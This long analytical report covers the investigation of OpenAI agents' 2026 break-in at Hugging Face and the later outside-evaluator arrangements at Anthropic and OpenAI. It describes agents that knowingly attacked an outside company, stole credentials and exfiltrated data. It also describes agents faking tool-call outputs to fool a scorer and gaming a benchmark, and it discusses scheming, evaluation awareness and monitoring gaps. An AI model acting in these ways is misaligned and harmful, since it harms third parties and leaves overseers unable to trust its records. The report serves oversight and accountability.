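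Wijk and colleagues measured what was missing by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. It then ran a larger check and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. When the investigators repeated their test on the final set of transcripts, they believed they had identified the agent behind 99 of 100 messages.

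The missing transcripts affected the investigators' understanding of the messages as well as the totals. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of some large project. It was the name of two agents, the second of which took over from the first and issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. A report based on the earlier data could have described the coordination but omitted one of the main coordinators.

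More seriously, agents had tampered with tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, so that the recorded output did not come from the recorded command. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of the technique but could not rule out subtler ones. Anyone who stopped after the second visit would have overestimated how reliable the transcripts were.

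OpenAI's report says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are compatible only if OpenAI meant different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators.

On 3 August, the investigators proposed that OpenAI give them wider data so they could judge whether they had seen everything relevant. They were also willing to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the full data would take substantial extra time to reconstruct. On 7 August, the investigators submitted a draft warning that they had probably seen only a minority of the attack. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that their data was incomplete and invited them back for a third visit to study a more complete set. The prospect of the warning being published probably helped bring about the invitation, though OpenAI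 may simply have finished collecting the data by then.

Even six days were too few to read the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had supplied the other 5% or so of the agents. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model lied to them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, readers asked whether OpenAI had allowed the investigators to use another company's model. That would have been a sensible precaution, although sending the transcripts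 to a rival's servers would have created other problems.

### The terms of publication

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The parties tried to agree on a description of each cut, and the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They stated that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

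Some of the noted cuts are easy to accept. OpenAI withheld the size of the agents' computing budgets and details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases.

The investigators first calculated that the agents' containers, the isolated environments in which they ran, had lost 7.5% of their running time to resets. They then lowered their estimate of the lost activity to 3–4%, but OpenAI also redacted their reasons. Readers therefore can't check an adjustment that makes the evidence look more complete. The message tracing gives the lower estimate some support, since only two of the 100 messages came from a period that a reset had wiped.

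OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators responded with corrections and changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". A developer will spot real mistakes about its own systems, but changes of emphasis and tone can alter what a reader remembers without changing any fact. If readers had OpenAI's comments and the private drafts, they could compare the versions, as they can with METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report.

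Wijk and colleagues acknowledged feeling pressure because METR usually needs developers' cooperation and because a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive claims. They praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and making staff available at a busy time, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

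One LessWrong commenter replied that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that nobody could call the result independent "in any sense". This overstates OpenAI's control, since it could remove information but could not write the conclusions, and many of the published findings are unflattering to the company. Still, nearly everything the investigators learned was non-public, so an unlimited right to redact it comes close to editorial control. The commenter's stronger point was that OpenAI could refuse access next time. They wanted investigators with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another reader thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's own account.

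The competing explanations of the agents' motive support having outside investigators examine the evidence too. In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to obtain ExploitGym solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and their scope did not include checking it, so neither side had reconciled the two accounts. Standing terms, such as those OpenAI later agreed with four outside assessors, could at least settle publication rights before an incident occurs.

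### What Hugging Face was owed

Hugging Face had to find out what the intruder had touched, where any stolen data had gone, and whether the intruder could return. These needs were more immediate than an investigator's interest in why the agents attacked or the public's interest in how dangerous such models are. Some of the information a victim needs, such as working passwords, would be dangerous to publish. A victim therefore needs its own channel for getting this information and can't be expected to wait six weeks for a public report.

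Hugging Face's security team had contained the attack and begun to reconstruct it, using open-source AI models, before OpenAI came forward. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

Records of actions can show little more than that about motive. The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI held, showed that they had recognised the attack as unethical and out of scope and had joined it anyway. It also showed that a leading agent had sent others to look for links between Hugging Face's network and the computers running their own test. A defender who thought the intruder only wanted a dataset might not have checked those links first.

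OpenAI's records could also help Hugging Face understand evidence on its own servers. One agent took a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Hugging Face could find these files but might need the agent's transcript to learn what they contained. Agents also posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board inside OpenAI, and Hugging Face had no way to see those posts.

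The two published accounts disagree about how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues say it found two, while OpenAI says it found 14. The difference matters mostly to Hugging Face, which needs the complete list because each credential belongs to a user whose account someone has to check. In another case, an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account. Hugging Face could identify the user, and OpenAI could trace where the agent sent the file, so a full warning to the user required information from both companies.

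OpenAI says it contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its cyber-capable models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published. OpenAI did not say in its July updates whether Hugging Face received any transcripts. A victim cannot easily insist on transcripts, because it needs the developer's help and may also be considering a legal claim. OpenAI had brought in CrowdStrike to help its outside lawyers, an arrangement that companies sometimes use to keep findings confidential.

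As a reasonable minimum, the developer should warn the victim as soon as it suspects that its model has entered the victim's systems. It should list the accounts, addresses and credentials involved, and say whether the agents have stopped. It should then share the parts of the transcripts that concern the victim's systems. Trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse, because the developer can remove details of training without removing the commands that its agents ran on the victim's machines. The victim has no comparable claim to the rest of the transcripts or to the model. It should remain free to publish what happened on its own systems, as Hugging Face did on 16 July. A confidentiality agreement signed in exchange for transcripts could prevent that.

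Smaller victims depend more on the developer. During the attack, the agents also used four accounts on other services and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services directly, but those owners may not be the people whose accounts the agents used. Someone with a leaked password probably lacks the security team and detailed logs that Hugging Face had, and may never learn of the intrusion unless the developer or the service tells them.

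A victim's logs would also help investigators. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from Hugging Face's published timeline, but both of their main datasets came from OpenAI. Hugging Face held a separate record of many of the same events. If an agent faked a command's output in its OpenAI transcript, comparing the transcript with Hugging Face's server log could have exposed the fake.

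## Anthropic's three levels of evaluator access

OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators had to agree on terms during an emergency. By October 2026, developers were negotiating longer-lasting terms with evaluators who would work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this arrangement in an essay of 12 September. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase specifies how much evidence an evaluator may publish.

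### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One person said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship.

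OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. These statements could all be true, because a developer has little need for a separate right to approve the text if the contract defines confidential information broadly enough.

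The negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators to stop trade secrets from reaching rivals. That might deter theft, but an employee worried about a model could hardly confide in an evaluator while a colleague watched. They also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer do what it did in 2026, when it tested internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI and assessed four companies in one report.

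METR's confidentiality rules already reduce the risk from insiders, but attackers also pose a risk. On 31 August, METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its API keys, which was for public models, and that attackers had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers have reason to worry about where their secrets are stored, but keeping the files on company laptops addresses that worry better than controlling an evaluator's conclusions.

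Evaluators had set out minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation, which can be as simple as not inviting an evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

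No outside rule settled these questions. The one-page accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how the reviews should work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators as lacking uniform rules and facing an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

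### What each level allows

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a scheme with three levels of access, which it was still developing. Reuters describes the levels as follows.

| Level | Information seen | Right to publish | Redactions | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrowly scoped investigation requires | Only with Anthropic's approval | No separate limit reported; Anthropic can refuse the whole report | SecureBio |
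| Second | More than at the first level | Without approval | Anthropic can require them; the evaluator can challenge them publicly | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Without approval | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones; the evaluator can challenge them publicly | METR |

Suppose, hypothetically, that an evaluator finds that Anthropic's monitoring missed 12 of 60 attempts to make a model misbehave unnoticed. At the first level, Anthropic could refuse to let the evaluator publish anything. At the second, the evaluator could publish its conclusion that the monitoring is unreliable. If Anthropic cut the description of the 12 attempts, the evaluator could say that it considered the cut unjustified. At the third, the evaluator would have the same right to publish and could also ask the monitoring staff whether they knew of the gap, and look for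 signs that a model had already escaped detection because of it.

Anthropic has some reason to require its approval of new evaluators' work. A newcomer might misread an internal document or fail to recognise a trade secret, and Anthropic cannot take back a secret once it is published. But Anthropic could address these risks with a right to comment on misreadings and redact secrets. Requiring approval also lets it block a report that is accurate and safe to publish.

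Evaluators at the first level also have a reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after SecureBio finishes its current review. SecureBio may well ignore this, but an evaluator that hopes to move up knows that Anthropic will decide. Anthropic could remove most of the pressure by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to move up, such as handling confidential files without a leak, and by promising that the evaluator's conclusions will not affect the decision.

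The term "embedded evaluator" does not specify a level of access. In September, Anthropic said that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator, but it had yet to give details of access and reporting. A month later, METR was the only evaluator at the third level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. Anthropic told Reuters that its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

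### METR's terms

Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may be more useful than the system access, because people who run a system every day often know about problems that no test was designed to find. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the particular settings of the test.

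METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. This is a clear improvement on terms that let an evaluator say only that something is missing.

News reports leave it unclear whether some information is excluded from sharing or whether Anthropic may redact it. The first reports, including CNA's, gave customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic could redact. Reuters later reported that customer data, privileged information and model architecture would "remain off limits". Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the categories as both excluded from sharing and open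 to redaction.

METR can use material that Anthropic later redacts to reach its conclusions, and can tell readers whether the redaction matters, but if it never sees the material, it can report only that it had no access. Withholding customer data from METR makes little difference to most risk assessments. Withholding details of a model's architecture matters more, because a design that let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out would weaken any safety argument based on people or software reading that reasoning. METR would need to know about such a change even if it could not publish anything about the design.

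The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked AI developers in general for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms do best on openness, and METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Anthropic's lack of a veto helps with timely publication, but the reported terms set no deadline for it to propose redactions. A long dispute over them could delay a report until it no longer mattered. Staff are encouraged to talk to METR, but that doesn't guarantee them privacy, which an employee with bad news may want.

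Measured against the September letter, the third level offers broad access and independent control of findings. The reported terms do not mention retaliation or specify what would happen if Anthropic asked for the six laptops back after a harsh report.

### What METR could publish in November

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the work began well before the embedding programme and is separate from it. METR carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October under broader redaction rights, so it shows what the October terms would have to change.

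| | November assessment | Third-level access |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An agreed range of internal data and about 15 staff interviews, with particularly sensitive topics excluded | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them |
| What Anthropic may redact | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories |
| What METR may say about a redaction | That it exists, and whether findings depend on it | Also that METR disagrees with it, and why |

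METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors.) The redactions included the detailed description of the data METR had used, leaving a summary. The information METR had seen included records of training compute, gains in the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. In a few cases, Anthropic considered relevant information too sensitive to give METR.

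The access still let METR make an estimate that outsiders could not have made. METR estimated that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that three of these models had finished training between July and October. Anthropic shared the models' scores but applied need-to-know to their names. METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that Anthropic used different codenames internally.

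The public version also shows how evidence can mislead a reader who has no one to interpret it. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. METR estimated overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

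On other points, readers have only METR's conclusion. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this assessment and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. The redaction is material, since whether the acceleration continues depends heavily on what might slow it down. If METR's researchers changed their minds as they saw more, other experts might have changed theirs too.

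METR accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. It says the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to interpret what they saw. By contrast, METR said in its earlier report on four companies that, apart from cuts noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A German translation of the November report, reposted by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, describes a table showing which key evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can use such a table to see what evidence is missing, but not which conclusion that evidence supports. Zvi thinks METR was implying that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR's doubts about how to read the evidence suggest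 that some of it could support a weaker conclusion.

Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish gave both this reason and the commercial one, called the decision a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates of the acceleration could be.

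The three narrow categories seem unlikely to justify most of these cuts. Records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staff productivity are not customer data or legal advice, and only some of them would reveal a model's architecture. If there were no other categories, Anthropic would have had to publish much more under its October terms. But the news reports give these three as examples, and Anthropic could define another for information that would help competitors train models faster. Even if drafted narrowly, that category could cover nearly everything METR found useful in November. The wording of the categories matters more than their number, and a published list would let outsiders see how much Anthropic had given up.

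The right to challenge redactions would have helped in any case. METR could have said, for example, that Anthropic cut a chart that would not have helped a rival, or that a rounded figure would have protected the secret and still supported the argument. Anthropic would then have had to defend a particular cut as well as redaction in general. But METR couldn't have proved its point without showing the chart, so most readers would have had to decide which organisation they trusted.

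The missing evidence is also relevant to whether Anthropic has complied with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Unless that analysis restores some of the evidence, the company will be judging its compliance using records that the public can't see. Zvi wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it use a subpoena.

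Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish an uncomfortable result eight weeks after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a finding that its models are improving twice as fast as before might attract as many investors as it puts off. A report that found careless security or broken monitoring at Anthropic would be a harder test of the new terms.

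### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for daily work. A resident inspector can follow a problem over months, learn whom to ask, and notice when people don't follow a written procedure. METR's 11-week assessment benefited from this kind of contact with two Anthropic researchers, who met with METR frequently, collected data and gave feedback. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration than these two.

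In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Large banks, he says, get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. Employee-level access gives the six evaluators as much to read as an employee has, and because they also have to design their own tests, they will leave a great deal unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Both men run or work for security firms and neither claims to have seen the arrangement from inside, but Krell's point about volume doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

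Six people can answer a few well-chosen questions but cannot certify that everything else is in order, and readers may assume from their presence that they have done so. METR could reduce this risk by listing in each report which systems and documents its staff examined and which they did not. Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether it lets the number of embedded evaluators grow as its models become more capable.

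Growth also depends on METR's staffing. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so if all six come from that group, one developer occupies nearly a quarter of them. Giving OpenAI, Google and Meta the same coverage would occupy almost all the rest. METR can afford to hire, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but qualified evaluators are scarce.

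The larger difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators, while a bank does not choose its examiner. Experts told Reuters that this casts doubt on the evaluators' independence. Punto Informatico reports that evaluators must be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. METR meets the funding condition, apart from the free usage it receives, and also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. But Anthropic could meet these conditions and still choose the qualified organisation it expected to be most lenient. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve outside reviewers of its risk reports, which gives some protection against a poor choice, but the company still proposes the names.

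Bank examiners also report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, so their work can have an effect even if the public never reads it. METR has no such power and can only persuade Anthropic's staff or publish its findings. Redactions therefore weaken METR's influence more than they would a bank examiner's, because publishing is METR's only way to put pressure on Anthropic from outside the company.

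## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

Under Anthropic's scheme, evaluators get more access as the company comes to trust them. OpenAI instead grants access for a particular claim or task, so each of its outside evaluators, which it calls assessors, sees different material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four of them. METR and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models.

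In November 2025, before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, or to add evidence for them. In September 2026, the company published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). One principle was that assessors should give OpenAI time to fix what they find before publishing it.

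### Four tasks and what each one opens

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, monitoring systems, training and test data, conversations with engineers, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

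| Assessor | Task | Material opened | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
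| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by examining models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with no further detail | No terms reported | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would test its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | No terms reported | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
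| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety arguments | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance | A report under Transluce's editorial control, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

METR has the most freedom over method. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and within the run that OpenAI selected, METR would set its own priorities and design experiments to draw out misbehaviour. The Hugging Face investigators could not do this, because they had no way to query the main model involved. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI says the scope is "less expansive" than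 METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.)

OpenAI's agreement with METR for a second assessment is only preliminary. The assessment would follow a trial in July and August, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more openness next time.

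Transluce has the shortest assignment, six weeks from early December, but has published the clearest terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space, and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

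Transluce will study at least one internal-only model and cannot publish results about it. This restriction is serious because the main model in the Hugging Face breach was also internal-only. If Transluce found early signs of similar behaviour in another such model, the public would not read about them. The findings would still reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is to receive the complete, unredacted version.

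Transluce can also appeal to that committee in a dispute over access or redactions. The dispute goes first to its contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can approach the committee directly if that fails. Most proposals for embedded assessment have no named body to hear appeals. Transluce does not say whether the committee can order OpenAI to hand something over.

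Goodfire's work is hard to call an assessment, because it has no stated claim to confirm or reject and its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as a fourth independent opinion.

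Granting access by claim follows need-to-know closely, since an assessor can't leak unrelated secrets it never receives. It also makes refusals easier to interpret. If Apollo needs training records to test a claim about training and OpenAI withholds them, Apollo can tell readers which claim it could not test.

The disadvantage is that no assessor covers problems that nobody has thought to make a claim about. An assessor checking whether training had rewarded deception, for example, would have had no reason to check the settings that left Anthropic's contractors without biological filters. Splitting the work four ways also separates judgements that depend on each other. Apollo will judge whether strong tests can provoke misbehaviour, while Transluce judges the quality of OpenAI's tests. If Transluce finds OpenAI's tests weak, Apollo should rely less on their results, so the two would benefit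 from comparing notes, as METR and Apollo did during Anthropic's 2025 pilot.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of their successors. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims to test:

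1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because never having seen a model attempt subversion is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an attempt. The second claim has another weakness, which is that a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

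That earlier work included stress-testing OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Apollo therefore knows the subject unusually well, but it may also judge methods it helped to test.

For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo access to the material listed in the table and to records of its training interventions. It will also provide computing power and access to researchers who can explain what Apollo finds. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. The first two grounds are narrow enough if OpenAI applies them honestly. Intellectual property is much broader and covers much of what Apollo needs for the first claim. The behavior a company rewards in its models is both a valuable secret and the best evidence of whether training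 encouraged subversion.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot.

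An unwelcome conclusion should therefore stay in the published report, though possibly without the evidence that would persuade a sceptic. METR's November report on Anthropic had the same problem. Apollo and Transluce both say OpenAI has a right to request redactions, which leaves some doubt about whether an assessor can refuse. Transluce's appeal process covers redactions as well as access, so refusing a request probably leads to a dispute.

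### One remark, from conversation to report

The most unusual part of Apollo's terms is that Apollo cannot publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

As an invented example, suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that the software monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents was off for one team for nine days in August. This is directly relevant to the third claim, because Apollo can't infer anything from an absence of alerts on days when the monitor wasn't running.

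Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. If the engineer is not on the list, they would have to make the remark with OpenAI's knowledge or keep quiet. Apollo can ask OpenAI to add someone to the list, but it first needs some reason to think that person is worth talking to.

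If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can use the remark as a lead. If it also has access to the monitoring logs, it can look for nine days with no entries. Once it finds them, it no longer depends on the engineer's word and can publish the gap. OpenAI could ask Apollo to leave out the team's name or a description of the monitoring software, but could not have the gap removed merely because it is embarrassing.

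Without the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the engineer's full account, Apollo can cite the company's statement. OpenAI might instead attest to something narrower, such as a brief interruption that affected a few users, and Apollo would then have to decide whether that matched the engineer's account closely enough to be worth publishing.

OpenAI might also decline. Apollo would then leave the remark out, but could say that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo might tell the public that it could not confirm continuous monitoring in August and so reached no view about that month. A careful reader would notice this, though it is much weaker than "the monitor was off for nine days".

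A rule of this kind makes sense because people misremember things and repeat rumours, and they speak more freely if they don't expect to find a casual remark in a published report. But OpenAI has the most reason to decline the attestation when a remark is true, damaging and hard to prove. OpenAI also learns from the request that somebody has talked, and with a short list of approved employees, it may easily guess who.

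In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, METR used staff interviews to check the company's formal answers. Under Apollo's rule, by contrast, the company's formal answer can determine whether the public learns what an employee said. Apollo could combine the two methods by asking for attestations on all its main assumptions before it spoke to anyone, then using its interviews to look for contradictions. A request for an attestation would no longer point to a particular employee, and an engineer who knew of an outage would have a specific statement to contradict.

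### The September pledge

On 12 September, two months before the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He was responding to Anthropic's pledge to admit such evaluators.

The November terms fall well short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also said that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service its staff use.

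Slack would be especially useful because people wrote the messages without an assessor in mind. If the monitor in the example really had been off for nine days, somebody would probably have complained about it there, and Apollo could have found the complaint without exposing the engineer. OpenAI has some reason to refuse full access, since Slack presumably also holds legal, personal and customer information. But it could give Apollo access to the channels where staff discuss training and monitoring, and let Apollo ask for others.

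Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work on its most advanced models, replied that assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, those "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims". This is a fair defence of basing access on the claims being assessed, but such access still differs from an employee's, because an employee can come across a problem that no claim covers.

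OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and to share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet approved and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally.

OpenAI had plenty to work from, although the industry has not settled on a standard. Charnock and colleagues had recommended detailed terms in September, METR had published its proposal in October, and Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Anthropic had also given six METR employees much broader access a month earlier. The lack of an industry standard better explains why the four agreements differ than why all four are narrow.

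Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it and the assessors are credible, but he says it does not meet Altman's commitment. He adds that the announcement refers to the White House accord on AI, not to that commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI says the work supports its promise under the accord to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is easier to satisfy because it is loosely worded. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger commitment, but hopes the pilot will lead to OpenAI meeting it.

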